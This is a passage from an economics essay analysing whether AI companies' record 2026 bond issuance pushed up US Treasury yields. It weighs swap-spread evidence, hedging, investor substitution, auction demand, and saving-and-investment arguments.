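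A much more dramatic figure comes from Michael Cembalest, chairman of market and investment strategy at JPMorgan. Tiarsmith (2026), in *AI Companies' Debt Now Equals 68% of New Long-Term U.S. Treasury Borrowing*, reports his estimate that the five hyperscalers and Nvidia had issued about $320 billion of debt by early September, including debt of separate companies whose data-centre leases they stand behind. Cembalest put the long-duration part at $303 billion in ten-year equivalents, equal to 68% of the Treasury's new long-duration borrowing. (Tiarsmith's summary has the companies "absorbing" that share of Treasury borrowing, which is a mistake. They are selling bonds, not buying the Treasury's.)

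Cembalest's $303 billion is smaller than the Dallas Fed's $360 billion, so the gap between Cembalest's 68% and the Dallas Fed's one-eighth comes entirely from their different Treasury totals. One-eighth implies a Treasury total of about $2.9 trillion in ten-year equivalents, and 68% implies about $450 billion. The Dallas Fed's total covers a full year and is too large to be net borrowing, since it exceeds the deficit even though much of the Treasury's debt has a short maturity. Cembalest's total covers about eight months and seems to include only long-term borrowing beyond what replaces old debt.

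Neither percentage exactly measures the AI companies' share of the extra risk that investors have to take on. A 10-year note that is about to mature has almost no duration left, so repaying it removes almost no interest-rate risk, while the new note that replaces it adds 7.8 years of duration. Refinancing therefore adds risk even when it raises no new money. The bonds that investors already own offset this added risk as they age, because they lose a little duration every year. The Treasury has far more ageing debt than the AI companies do, so the AI companies' share of the net increase in risk is probably well above an eighth.

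### A test based on swap spreads

Little public information exists about companies' swaps, so De Vere and colleagues looked for traces of them in market prices. They used the slope between 10- and 30-year yields, which is the 30-year Treasury yield minus the 10-year yield. They also used the swap spread, defined here as the 30-year Treasury yield minus the 30-year swap rate, the fixed rate dealers quote for a 30-year swap.

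If the Treasury sells many more long bonds, the 30-year Treasury yield should rise relative to both the 10-year yield and the swap rate. If companies use more swaps to fix their borrowing costs, the gap between the 10-year and 30-year yields should also widen, but the swap rate should rise more than the Treasury yield because the companies are trading swaps. If the gap widens without the 30-year Treasury yield rising relative to the swap rate, that would be a sign that something other than Treasury sales is adding risk.

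Many other factors also affect both gaps, so De Vere and colleagues didn't compare them directly. They measured how strongly each gap moved with the 10-year term premium, which should rise when the supply of interest-rate risk increases, and looked for changes in those relationships. Nobody can observe the term premium, and models produce different estimates of it, so they repeated the analysis with three widely used estimates.

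The slope had become more sensitive to the term premium on all three. The swap spread had become less sensitive on two and modestly more sensitive on the third. De Vere and colleagues concluded that the slope and the swap spread were diverging, as they would expect if AI financing were adding risk through swaps.

The result is suggestive, but other things could have produced it. A utility or property company that swaps its loans into fixed rates would affect prices in the same way as a data-centre owner that does so. A regulatory change that made it cheaper for banks to hold Treasuries would also have the same effect, because it would lower Treasury yields relative to swap rates. De Vere and colleagues mention fiscal, monetary and regulatory policy as influences on the slope and the swap spread. The term-premium estimates also come from Treasury yields, so they are not independent of the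 slope.

Even if AI borrowing did cause the divergence, the test can't show how many basis points it added to yields, because the test measures only changes in sensitivity. The note also appeared in February, before most of the year's bond sales and most of the rise in yields.

### Hedging and rate locks

Some buyers want a corporate bond's credit spread without its interest-rate risk. A bank could buy $10 billion of 30-year Amazon bonds and sell $9.2 billion of 30-year Treasuries, which carry the same interest-rate risk based on the durations given earlier. If yields rise, the bank loses money on the Amazon bonds, but it avoids a loss on Treasuries it had owned or gains on those it sold short. *Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand* (2026), a report by the American custody bank BNY, describes banks and broker-dealers as "mechanically" selling Treasuries in this way when companies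 issue new bonds.

TwentyFour Asset Management says that other buyers hedge in the same way, and calls this "a second round of selling pressure" on Treasuries. But hedging doesn't double the amount of risk. If a pension fund buys the Amazon bonds without hedging, it bears the risk itself, while if a bank buys them and sells Treasuries, the risk passes to whoever buys those Treasuries. Either way, the market has to absorb $17.7 billion in ten-year equivalents. Hedging does bring the risk to the Treasury market more directly, so it can put pressure on Treasury prices even if no pension fund or insurer has switched from government to corporate bonds.

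Hedging also complicates the Dallas Fed test. A bank that hedges with Treasuries pushes Treasury yields up relative to swap rates, while a bank that hedges with swaps does the opposite. If most buyers of AI bonds hedged with Treasuries, their hedging would look much like extra government borrowing.

Some of the selling happens before a company issues its bonds. A company that plans to issue 30-year bonds in six weeks may worry that yields will rise in the meantime. It can use a Treasury lock to agree on a Treasury yield with a bank today. If the yield is higher than that when the lock ends, the bank pays the company enough to make up for the extra interest on its new bonds. If the yield is lower, the company pays the bank. The bank would lose money if yields rose, so it protects itself by selling Treasuries at the start.

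A swap lock works the same way but fixes the swap rate. It costs less but protects imperfectly, because companies usually price their bonds as a spread over Treasuries, and Treasury yields can move differently from the swap rate. Becker (2026) reports in *Swap spread swings push US corporates to rethink locks* that companies were considering switching to the costlier Treasury locks in October because swap spreads were volatile. If many switched, more of the selling before a bond sale would be in Treasuries.

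These sales differ in how long they last:

- The bank behind a Treasury lock normally buys its Treasuries back when the company prices its bonds and the lock ends.
- A dealer that holds new corporate bonds only until it can resell them buys back its hedge as it sells the bonds, often within days or weeks.
- A bank or hedge fund that wants to earn the credit spread for years has to keep its hedge for as long as it keeps the bond.
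- A data-centre company that has swapped a floating-rate loan usually keeps the swap for most or all of the life of the loan.

A rate lock mostly brings the effect of the bond sale forward by a few weeks. When the lock ends, the bank buys back its Treasuries, but investors take on the interest-rate risk of the new bonds the same day, which roughly offsets the purchase. Yields should fall back only if the lock covered more bonds than the company went on to sell, or if traders had pushed Treasury prices too low in anticipation.

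### Whether the supply of risk has surged

According to ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS, the Financial Times' finance blog, FT Alphaville, concluded on 24 September 2026 that the big technology companies were adding interest-rate risk but that their borrowing wasn't the main reason yields had risen. Despite record sales, the corporate bond market was growing more slowly than the Treasury market. Bank of America's full-year forecasts are consistent with this. TwentyFour Asset Management reports that the bank expected companies to sell $2.1 trillion of investment-grade bonds, or $750 billion net of repayments. The net figure is well under half of the federal deficit.

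The blog also compared the supply of interest-rate risk so far in 2026 with the supply by the same point in 2025. The hyperscalers accounted for about half of the change in the gross amount, but they can still be a small part of the total. If, for illustration, supply had grown from $3 trillion to $3.3 trillion in ten-year equivalents, half of the increase would be $150 billion, or less than 5% of the new total.

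The Treasury's decisions help explain why the companies' share of the change is so large. In August the Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee, a group of bankers and investors, recommended keeping note and bond auctions the same size, although it thought the Treasury might need larger ones in the 2027 fiscal year (*Report to the Secretary of the Treasury*, 2026). When auction sizes stay the same, the Treasury covers any extra deficit mainly with short-term bills, which carry hardly any interest-rate risk. Almost any growth in long-term corporate borrowing then looks large compared with the change in the Treasury's long-term borrowing.

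The change in supply is more useful than the total for explaining why yields rose in 2026, and half of the change is a substantial share. But this comparison leaves out the stock of debt. Even auctions of a constant size can add to the interest-rate risk that investors hold, and investors may demand higher yields as that risk accumulates. The Treasury could therefore have contributed to the rise without selling more long-term debt than the year before.

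PIMCO had argued earlier in the year that the "duration supply shock has not fully arrived". It pointed out that in late May the average durations of two large bond indices, one covering US corporate bonds and the other the broader US investment-grade market, were still well below their post-pandemic peaks. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because average duration falls when yields rise. A new 30-year bond has a duration of 19.7 if it yields 3%, and 13.8 if it yields 6%. Average duration also doesn't measure how many bonds there are, so total risk can grow while the average falls.

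Excluding the hyperscalers, 30-year bonds made up less than 10% of investment-grade dollar sales, the lowest share in several years, according to PIMCO. BNY's *Hyperscaler credit* also finds that other companies are avoiding very long bonds and attributes this to the steeper Treasury yield curve. These companies need less cash than the hyperscalers, so they can be choosier about when they borrow for thirty years. When one of them sells $10 billion of 10-year bonds instead of 30-year bonds, it reduces supply by about $8 billion of ten-year equivalents, offsetting nearly half the interest-rate risk from a $10 billion hyperscaler sale of 30-year bonds.

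## Which investors switch, and why Treasury yields rather than corporate spreads would rise

The effect of hyperscalers' long bonds on Treasuries depends largely on what the bonds' buyers would otherwise have held. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert Financial, says in The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026) that an investor who might have bought a Treasury "might decide to buy Microsoft" instead. Some investors can make this switch easily, but others face rules that discourage it or have few Treasuries to switch out of.

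### Which buyers can switch

Pension funds and life insurers can readily switch from Treasuries to AI companies' bonds. They owe fixed sums decades from now and want bonds that pay out at about the same time. A 30-year Alphabet bond meets this need about as well as a 30-year Treasury and yields more. TwentyFour Asset Management argues that when Amazon or Alphabet sells $5 billion or $6 billion of 30-year bonds, the company competes directly with the Treasury for these investors' money. Company pension funds have another reason to switch. Under US accounting rules, companies value their pension obligations using the yields on high-quality corporate bonds, so a fund that owns such bonds has assets that rise and fall with its obligations.

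There are limits to how much money would move from Treasuries to AI companies' bonds. US life insurers already own far more corporate bonds than Treasuries, so many of them would buy Alphabet's bonds in place of some other company's debt. Institutions also cap their lending to any one company. A fund with a 2% cap could put at most 10% of its money into the five hyperscalers, however attractive their bonds were.

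A fund that tracks a broad bond index has to switch from Treasuries to new corporate bonds whatever the price, unless new money comes in. The index contains Treasuries, mortgage bonds and corporate bonds in proportion to the amount outstanding. Suppose the index covers $20 trillion of bonds, half of them Treasuries, and the hyperscalers add $200 billion. A $100 billion fund then needs about $1 billion of the new bonds. If no new money comes in, it raises about half of that by selling Treasuries. MSCI cites such investors as an example of those for whom corporate bonds compete directly with Treasuries.

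The same rule helps the Treasury when the government's debt grows faster than companies' debt, as it did in 2026. The funds' share of Treasuries probably increased, unless all of the difference came from short-term bills, which these indices leave out. A fund that tracks only corporate bonds has no Treasuries to sell.

Banks have strong reasons to keep their Treasuries. Regulators let them count Treasuries in full towards the assets they must be able to sell in a crisis, and require no capital against the risk of default. Corporate bonds count at a discount, if at all, and do require capital. Foreign central banks also have reason to keep Treasuries, because they may need to raise dollars within hours to support their currencies. Private foreign investors are freer to switch to corporate bonds.

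### Foreign purchases

Yardeni's evidence for switching comes from those private foreign investors. Over twelve months they bought a net $390 billion of US corporate bonds and $329 billion of Treasury notes and bonds, according to figures Axios published in August. In the twelve months to October 2023, they had bought $193.3 billion of corporate bonds and $458.7 billion of Treasuries, according to Yardeni Research's *US Flow of Funds* (2023). Between the two periods, annual purchases of corporate bonds rose by almost $200 billion and purchases of Treasuries fell by about $130 billion, which is consistent with investors switching.

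Only a small part of the $390 billion may have gone to AI companies. According to BNY, hyperscalers account for a little over 12% of investment-grade bond sales in 2026. If foreigners bought in that proportion, they spent roughly $50 billion on hyperscaler bonds. The official "corporate bonds" category also includes state and local government bonds, according to *Foreign Net Transactions of U.S. Long-Term Corporate Bonds*, a data series published on FRED by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

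Lotfi Karoui, a credit strategist at PIMCO, also finds strong foreign demand for corporate bonds but explains the weakness in Treasuries differently. In *Still Buying America*, Karoui (2026) reports that foreigners bought a net $216 billion of corporate bonds from January to May 2026, 32% more than in the same months of any year since the global financial crisis. Their net purchases of Treasuries were the lowest since 2021. Private investors still bought $165 billion of Treasuries, but central banks and other official buyers added only $6 billion. A steep fall in official buying is poor evidence for reverse crowding out, because official buyers are the foreign investors least likely to switch to corporate bonds such as Amazon's.

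Karoui thinks the most likely explanation is that other governments' bonds now yield enough for foreign investors to keep their money at home. After paying to hedge the currency risk, a Japanese investor gets a lower yield from a 10-year Treasury than from a 10-year Japanese government bond.

This could produce Yardeni's figures even without AI companies' borrowing. Suppose a Treasury yields 5%, a corporate bond yields 6%, and hedging the dollar costs a Japanese insurer 3% a year. After hedging, the insurer earns 2% on the Treasury and 3% on the corporate bond. If the yield on Japanese government bonds rises from 1.5% to 2.5%, the insurer has a reason to stop buying Treasuries but not corporate bonds. The flows would look like a switch from Treasuries to corporate bonds, although the cause was the rise in Japanese yields.

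### BNY's holdings data

BNY reports that the banks and broker-dealers whose securities it holds in custody cut their long-term Treasuries by 12% in 2026 and raised their holdings of investment-grade corporate bonds by 9%. It infers that investors are rotating from Treasuries to corporate bonds "on the margin". But banks have weaker reasons to switch than almost any other investors, and some of their selling was probably done to hedge purchases of corporate bonds.

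Other investors' holdings fit the argument less well. Pension funds, endowments and similar owners also cut their long-term Treasuries, but they were the only group that did not add corporate bonds. Investment managers increased their Treasuries by more than 50%, from a smaller base. By November, the trade publication Risk.net was describing insurers and pension funds as turning to tech giants' debt (Baird-Remba, 2026, *Will hyperscaler debt send Treasury yields up the wall?*), so pension funds may have started buying corporate bonds later.

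BNY's clients also don't fully represent the market. In its other report, BNY finds that insurers added $18 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2026, investment managers $12 billion and non-financial companies $3 billion. These additions total $33 billion, in a year when companies had already sold more than $1.5 trillion. BNY's foreign clients reduced their holdings by about $1 billion, while the national data show foreigners buying heavily.

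Even complete data on holdings couldn't establish cause and effect. A bank can sell a Treasury only if another investor buys it, so the change of owner doesn't show which of them was keener to trade. A bank that expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates would have cut its long Treasuries even if AI companies hadn't borrowed. According to The Straits Times, hedge funds owned 7% of Treasuries at the end of 2025 and have since reduced their share. That reduction could raise yields whether or not the funds bought any corporate bonds.

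The percentages may also reflect price changes, if BNY measures holdings at market value. A 30-year Treasury loses about 6% of its value when its yield rises by 40 basis points, roughly the increase between January and late summer. Lower prices, rather than sales, could therefore account for up to half of the banks' 12% decline.

### A two-bond model

Even if some investors switch, Treasury yields won't necessarily rise while spreads stay the same, and Yardeni's argument depends on that outcome. A small model shows what the outcome requires. Its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimated from the market.

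There are two bonds, a Treasury and a corporate bond. For each basis point that a bond's yield rises, investors move another $10 billion into it from cash, shares or elsewhere. For each basis point that the spread widens, they also move *b* billion dollars from Treasuries to corporate bonds. A large *b* means investors see the two as close substitutes.

Companies now sell an extra $200 billion of bonds and the government sells nothing extra. If the corporate yield rises by *c* basis points and the Treasury yield by *t*, demand matches supply when:

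10*c* + *b*(*c* − *t*) = 200

10*t* − *b*(*c* − *t*) = 0

The first line says that new money and money from Treasuries must together buy the $200 billion. The second says that new money must replace whatever leaves Treasuries. Solving them gives:

rise in the spread = 100 ÷ (5 + *b*)

rise in the Treasury yield = 10*b* ÷ (5 + *b*)

| *b*, in $ billion per basis point | Spread widens by | Treasury yield rises by | Corporate yield rises by |
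|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 basis points | 0 | 20 basis points |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 20 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 95 | 1 | 9.5 | 10.5 |

If nobody switches, the companies bear the whole effect and Treasury yields don't change. If *b* is 95, the spread has to widen by only one basis point to move $95 billion out of Treasuries. The government then has to raise that $95 billion from other investors, and its yield has to rise by 9.5 basis points to attract them. Yardeni's argument is close to this last row. It is coherent, and it predicts that the spread will barely change.

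The two yields rise by a combined 20 basis points in every row, so switching only moves part of the increase from the companies to the government. The government's part would be smaller if the Treasury market could draw on more new money, which seems likely given its size. If each basis point brought in $30 billion of new demand for Treasuries instead of $10 billion, Treasury yields in the last row would rise by 4.6 basis points and the spread would widen by 1.5.

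The model also shows a weakness in Yardeni's inference. When investors treat the bonds as near-substitutes, a steady spread gives almost no information about whose borrowing raised yields. If *b* stays at 95 and the government sells the extra $200 billion instead of the companies, Treasury yields rise by 10.5 basis points, corporate yields rise by 9.5, and the spread narrows by one. The spread moves by several basis points in an ordinary week, so nobody could use it to tell the two cases apart. If the government and the companies each sell an extra $200 billion, both yields rise by 20 basis points and the spread doesn't change.

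### What spreads did in 2026

The average investment-grade spread stayed narrow. BNY found it close to its lowest level since the pandemic, and at the end of November Brill put it in the high 70s of basis points.

But this average is not a sensitive test of Yardeni's argument. Hyperscalers make up nearly 5% of the main dollar index of investment-grade bonds, according to Karoui (2026), in *The AI Split Between U.S. Dollar and Euro Investment Grade*. If their spreads widened by 30 basis points and all others stayed the same, the average would rise by about 1.5 basis points.

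TwentyFour Asset Management reports that hyperscalers' spreads widened by around 30 basis points during 2026 and that the 30-year Treasury yield rose by roughly 40. If spreads on the hyperscalers' long-term bonds also widened by 30 basis points, their long-term borrowing costs rose by about 70 basis points, and wider spreads accounted for more than two-fifths of that. Yardeni's statement that the market adjusted "not through higher corporate borrowing costs relative to Treasuries" is therefore wrong about the companies at the centre of his argument, though it fairly describes the average company.

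Murugaboopathy reports a smaller widening. The median spread on hyperscaler bonds of more than 20 years rose from 108.5 basis points in 2025 to 118 in 2026, and the medians for shorter bonds also rose by about 10. These figures compare different bonds sold at different times, many of them before the summer, so they probably understate how much the spread on any one bond widened. The investment firm Sage Advisory estimates that Amazon's July bond sale alone widened the spread on one of the company's existing 30-year bonds by about 20 basis points.

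John Queen, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, calls the result "a tale of two markets" in Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market*. Some hyperscaler-type companies rated AA or A now pay spreads typical of BBB or even BB, the highest rating below investment grade, while other companies' spreads remain near historic lows. Loren Moran of Wellington Management says in Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) that investors have cash but many prefer to lend it outside AI. Recent bonds financing pharmaceutical and insurance takeovers sold with little or no discount.

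This split is hard to reconcile with a simple version of reverse crowding out. An investor who doesn't want more Amazon bonds can buy a drug company's bonds instead, which should be closer substitutes than Treasuries. It would be odd if the glut of AI companies' bonds raised Treasury yields without widening the drug company's spread.

A 30-year Amazon bond adds both interest-rate risk, which every long bond carries, and risk specific to Amazon to the market. If investors want a higher return for bearing interest-rate risk, yields on Treasuries, drug companies' bonds and Amazon's bonds all rise together, and the drug companies' spreads don't change. If investors also want a higher return for holding so much Amazon debt, only Amazon's spread widens. AI companies' borrowing could therefore raise Treasury yields even when other companies' spreads stay the same, but the spreads aren't evidence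 that it does.

### MSCI's argument about substitution

MSCI expected a weaker effect on Treasuries because the spreads had widened. When highly rated AI companies could borrow at almost the same rate as the government, their bonds were close substitutes for Treasuries. As their spreads approach those of ordinary investment-grade companies, the bonds become less like Treasuries and compete with them less directly.

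In the model, *b* falls, but it has to fall a long way to make much difference. A drop from 95 to 20 reduces the rise in Treasury yields only from 9.5 basis points to 8, and even when *b* is 5, Treasury yields rise half as much as they would if the bonds were identical.

The reason spreads widened also matters. If investors now see the companies as riskier, a cautious pension fund may no longer accept their bonds in place of Treasuries, as MSCI supposes. If the companies are as safe as before but have sold too many bonds, investors earn more for the same risk, which should draw more money out of Treasuries.

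Karoui compared Amazon's and Alphabet's euro bonds with their dollar bonds of the same duration from March to early August. The dollar bonds did worse, even though a company's default risk is the same in either currency. By then, hyperscalers had added nearly $120 billion to the dollar index and about €22 billion to the euro index, net of repayments. Karoui concludes that dollar investors were tiring of the supply.

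Apollo's Torsten Slok drew the opposite conclusion from credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. Chief Investment Officer reports that their cost had risen for hyperscalers and stayed steady for banks, which Slok took as a sign that investors were reassessing the hyperscalers' ability to pay. But MSCI points out that banks also buy the swaps to stay within their limits on lending to one company, so heavy borrowing can raise the swaps' cost even when nobody is worried about default.

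MSCI also notes, against its own argument, that investors should in theory spread their money across all available debt according to the return each kind offers for its risk. A large new supply of any debt would then draw some money from the rest. Many frictions limit this switching, but MSCI still expects some effect, especially when the volume is this large. The model's first row, which assumes no switching, is therefore unrealistic. Estimating how much investors actually switch requires more than data on spreads.

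### Whether Treasuries have lost some of their appeal

The average corporate spread could be narrow even if AI bonds haven't caused investors to move money. Investors have long accepted a lower yield on Treasuries than safety from default alone would justify, because Treasuries are easy to sell in a panic and lenders accept them as collateral almost everywhere. If investors now value these advantages less, perhaps because the government has issued so much debt, Treasury yields would rise relative to other yields, narrowing corporate spreads. Axios notes that Microsoft already has a higher credit rating than the US government.

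Swap rates provide a partial check because they are also long-term dollar interest rates but depend less on the supply of Treasuries. Karoui's *Rich Spreads, Cheap Treasuries, and an Incomplete Explanation* reports that in July 2026 the 10-year Treasury yield was unusually high relative to the 10-year swap rate. Corporate spreads looked less extreme compared with their history since 2010 when measured against swap rates instead of Treasury yields. So some of the narrowness that Yardeni noticed comes from high Treasury yields rather than investors' eagerness to own corporate bonds.

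Karoui doubts that this explains much about how spreads move. Excluding February to April 2020, monthly changes in the gap between Treasury yields and swap rates had almost no relationship with changes in US investment-grade spreads. Karoui attributes movements in spreads mainly to companies' finances, investors' appetite for risk and flows of money. The article accepts that monthly changes would miss a slow decline in Treasuries' appeal over several years. The effect of Treasury prices could also easily be hidden by the other things that move spreads in a month.

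Timing is a bigger problem if this reading is meant to explain 2026. By then, investors had been making the argument about cheap Treasuries for two years. That argument helps explain why average spreads were so low, but it explains less well why Treasury yields rose when they did.

High yields can also keep spreads narrow by attracting buyers who care about the total yield rather than the spread. An insurer that has promised its customers 4.5% makes the same profit on a 5.5% bond whether the spread is 0.8 points or 1.2. Brill reports that investment-grade yields are near the 80th percentile of their range over the past decade, which supports demand even though spreads are thin. BNY gives the same explanation for the narrow spreads. In this account, Treasury yields rise first, for whatever reason, and narrow spreads follow, whereas Yardeni argues that demand for corporate bonds pushes up Treasury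 yields. BNY thinks both happen to some extent, with high yields attracting buyers to hyperscaler debt, which lets the companies issue more of it and so adds marginally to Treasury yields.

### Auctions, order books and concessions

If investors were leaving Treasuries for AI bonds, demand at government auctions should have weakened while demand for the companies' bonds stayed strong. Early in the year, both were strong. In February, the 30-year Treasury auction drew record demand for a sale of that maturity, led by overseas buyers (Ma, 2026). The same month, investors placed nearly $5 of orders for every dollar of hyperscaler bonds. A $22 billion auction of 30-year Treasuries, held days after Amazon's record bond sale in March, also drew solid demand, though yields had jumped since the start of the Iran war, making the Treasuries more attractive.

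The auctions then weakened. Traders deal in a new Treasury bond shortly before its auction, and the yield they agree on is a forecast of the result. If the auction yield is higher than that forecast, the auction has a "tail". BNY finds that the 30-year auctions have had tails since April. The bid-to-cover ratio, which is the amount bid divided by the amount on sale, also fell modestly over the year at the 20- and 30-year auctions.

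Demand for the companies' bonds is harder to judge, because Amazon's $25 billion sale in July distorts the trend. Estimates of orders for that sale range from 1.4 times the amount on offer (BNY) to 2.5 times (Ma (2026), in *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt*), perhaps because they cover different maturities or stages of the sale. Either is a poor result. But for 30-year bonds, TwentyFour Asset Management gives ratios of 3.6 for Meta, 4.5 for Oracle and 4.6 for Alphabet's August sale, all above the 2026 average of 2.98 for investment-grade sales. BNY finds that, excluding Amazon's sale, orders for hyperscalers' bonds held up well through the year. Much of the collapse in Apollo's ratio by July may therefore be due to Amazon, which surprised its buyers.

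Order books can also overstate demand. Investors often ask for more bonds than they want because they expect to receive only part of their order, and a generous yield attracts more orders. The new-issue concession, the extra yield that a company offers over its own existing bonds, is a useful second measure. Alphabet's August sale had a full order book, but the company paid a concession of more than 20 basis points. Amazon also paid more than 20 in July, while Nvidia had paid only 5 in mid-June. LPL Financial's *AI’s New Frontier* (2026) puts the average for AI companies at about 12 basis points, compared with about 2.5 for the broader market. Murugaboopathy's median for hyperscalers also rose to 12, from 2.25 in 2025.

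BNY shows that the 30-year Treasury yield and the spreads on hyperscalers' 30-year bonds rose together from late June, so both the government and the hyperscalers were paying more to sell long bonds. That looks more like investors becoming less willing to hold long bonds, especially hyperscalers', than like investors switching from Treasuries to hyperscalers' bonds.

BNY itself sees no broader loss of appetite for Treasuries and says bid-to-cover ratios "remain within historical ranges". The first auction tails also came in April, when the war had already pushed yields up and more than two months before hyperscalers' spreads began to widen.

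## Whether AI investment raises interest rates through saving and growth

AI companies could raise Treasury yields even if no investor sold a Treasury to buy an Amazon bond. In the textbook account, interest rates depend on how much people want to save and how much companies and governments want to spend beyond their income. Selling bonds is only one way to move money from savers to those companies and governments.

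### Saving and investment

The textbook account uses the real interest rate, which is the ordinary (nominal) rate minus expected inflation. A lender who earns 5% while prices rise by 2.5% gains about 2.5% in purchasing power. Households, companies and foreigners supply funds when they spend less than they earn, and a higher real rate usually encourages them to save more. Companies use the funds to invest, and governments use them to cover deficits. The natural rate of interest is the real rate that keeps saving and investment in balance.

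Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI companies decide to invest an extra $500 billion a year, and that each percentage-point rise in the real interest rate attracts $400 billion of extra saving and makes other companies and home builders cancel $600 billion of projects. The real rate then has to rise by half a point, at which savers supply another $200 billion and other companies and home builders cancel $300 billion of projects.

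This result doesn't depend on how the companies pay for their investment. If Amazon sells $10 billion of shares instead of bonds, the buyers have $10 billion less to put into Treasuries. If it spends its own cash, it withdraws money it had been lending to a bank or to the government. On this account, the record bond sales are a result of the investment boom, and rates would rise even without them. If Amazon instead borrowed $10 billion only to buy back its own shares, the real rate shouldn't change, because the former shareholders would have $10 billion to lend.

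AI investment is large enough to affect interest rates. *How is AI influencing interest rates*, a Minneapolis Fed article (Horwich, 2026), reports that capital spending by the five hyperscalers was $200 billion in 2024 and should approach $1 trillion by 2027. Total US private investment is about $5.5 trillion. Goldman Sachs' trading desk, quoted by Pound Sterling Live (2026), concludes that real rates have to rise until the market can absorb both this spending and "massive sovereign deficits". It expects companies and households to do most of the cutting back, since governments rarely choose austerity.

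Yet total private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, because housing and, to a lesser extent, other construction have shrunk. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, told Horwich that the country hasn't increased the amount it invests "in the aggregate". In Horwich's account, the housing slump has so far limited the pressure on rates.

But total investment can stay flat even if AI spending pushes up interest rates. In the example above, if saving didn't respond to interest rates at all, the AI companies' $500 billion would displace $500 billion of other investment. The total would be unchanged, and the real rate would rise by 0.83 points instead of 0.5. So a flat total could mean that AI has put no pressure on rates, or that it has put a lot of pressure on them and reduced home building. Which is right depends on why housing is weak. Mortgage rates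 jumped in 2022, before the data-centre boom, which suggests that AI spending at first replaced housing investment that had already fallen. But Horwich also mentions that data centres raise construction costs and may attract funds that would have gone into homes.

Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, put US spending on data centres and chip factories at about 1% of GDP in mid-2025, similar to the shale oil boom of the 2010s and half the size of the rise in technology investment in the 1990s. They cited forecasts that annual data-centre spending would grow by $100 billion to $225 billion over five years. These comparisons are becoming dated. Between 2024 and 2026 the hyperscalers' total capital spending grew by about $550 billion, although some of that was abroad or not for AI.

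### Whether there is a fixed pool of money

In September 2026 Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, said that hyperscalers' fundraising partly explained the rise in yields because "the competition for capital is real". Roytburg (2026), in *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up*, explains the argument by saying that "there is only so much money to lend at any given time". ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS objects to the idea that the amount of savings is fixed.

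Suppose Amazon sells $10 billion of 30-year bonds to a pension fund and spends all of it on a data centre.

| | Pension fund owns | Amazon owns | Suppliers and workers own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | $10 billion in the bank | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |
| After the sale | $10 billion of Amazon bonds | $10 billion in the bank, and owes $10 billion | Nothing yet |
| After the spending | $10 billion of Amazon bonds | A $10 billion data centre, and owes $10 billion | $10 billion in the bank |

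Bank deposits total $10 billion at every stage. The money has moved from the pension fund to the people who built the data centre, and they could lend it to the Treasury the next day. Some of the money goes abroad. Aldasoro and colleagues use a rule of thumb that the building accounts for a quarter of the cost and the equipment for the rest, and much of that equipment comes from Asia. A Taiwanese chip maker that receives dollars may keep them in a US bank, buy Treasuries or sell the dollars to someone who must then choose a dollar asset.

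If a bank buys the bonds instead, it can pay by adding $10 billion to Amazon's account. Nobody has to give up a deposit first, and total deposits rise by $10 billion. The bank needs enough capital to cover possible losses, which limits how many bonds it can buy this way.

Taken literally, then, Roytburg's explanation is wrong. But the objection doesn't refute the textbook account, which depends on what people do with their income, because the table ends before they do anything with it. Saving equals investment in the last row because any income the suppliers and workers haven't yet spent counts as saving by definition. They may not want to save all of it. Suppose they would rather spend $8 billion on cars, holidays and kitchens.

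If there are idle workers and factories, businesses can meet this demand by producing more. The people they hire then spend 80% of their own pay, and so on. Leaving aside taxes and imports, total income grows by $50 billion. People want to save $10 billion of that, which is what the data centre cost, so interest rates don't need to rise.

If workers and factories are already fully occupied, the extra spending mostly raises prices. The Federal Reserve would then raise interest rates until other people spent less, or the country would have to import more. Either way, the shortage is of labour, power and equipment rather than money, and Amazon gets its electricians and transformers because someone else does without them.

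There are signs of such shortages in 2026. Horwich reports that Apple raised the price of the iPad Air by 25% and that Nintendo raised the price of its Switch 2 console, both citing the cost of memory and storage. Data centres have also pushed up the price of steel, and steel makers blame them for higher electricity prices. Price rises for a few products aren't general inflation, and central banks often ignore them if they expect them to be brief. McKay thinks the pressure from AI could last longer, because construction may continue for years. He also thinks AI has so far added more to demand than to what the economy can produce.

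The table also shows investors' willingness to bear risk, the other limit that the objection doesn't rule out. The pension fund started with a bank deposit and ended with a 30-year bond, and the argument about duration is based on that change.

The textbook upward pressure on rates should therefore build when companies spend, or when investors learn that they will, rather than when they borrow. It should work largely through what investors expect the Federal Reserve to do.

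### Expected growth and the supply of saving

AI could also raise rates by making people save less. Someone who expects to earn twice as much in ten years has less reason to put money aside, and may borrow. If everyone expects this, lenders can charge more. Economists often summarise the idea in a formula called the Ramsey rule:

real interest rate = impatience + aversion to uneven consumption × expected growth

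Impatience is the extra return people want for waiting to consume, even if their income won't change. Aversion to uneven consumption is how much they dislike consuming less now than later. The stronger this aversion, the higher the interest rate needed to persuade them to save when they expect to become richer.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, set impatience at 1% and aversion at 1. Growth of 1% a year then gives a real rate of 2%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the real rate would be 31%. A smaller change is more relevant to 2026. If investors raised their growth forecast from 2% to 2.5%, the real rate would rise from 3% to 3.5%. With an aversion of 2, it would rise by one percentage point. The range of values in the paper implies an aversion between 0.5 and 5, so the same half-point of growth could add between 25 and 250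 basis points. The effect on a 10-year yield depends on forecast average growth over the ten years, so it is half as large if the extra growth starts only in the sixth year.

Uncertainty about growth lowers the real rate, because people save more when they are unsure what they will earn. A common version of the formula subtracts half the variance of growth multiplied by the square of the aversion. With an aversion of 2, an increase in the standard deviation of growth from 2 to 4 percentage points would lower the real rate by 24 basis points. In the formula, the fear that AI could kill everyone raises the real rate, because people who doubt they will live to spend their savings behave as if they were more impatient.

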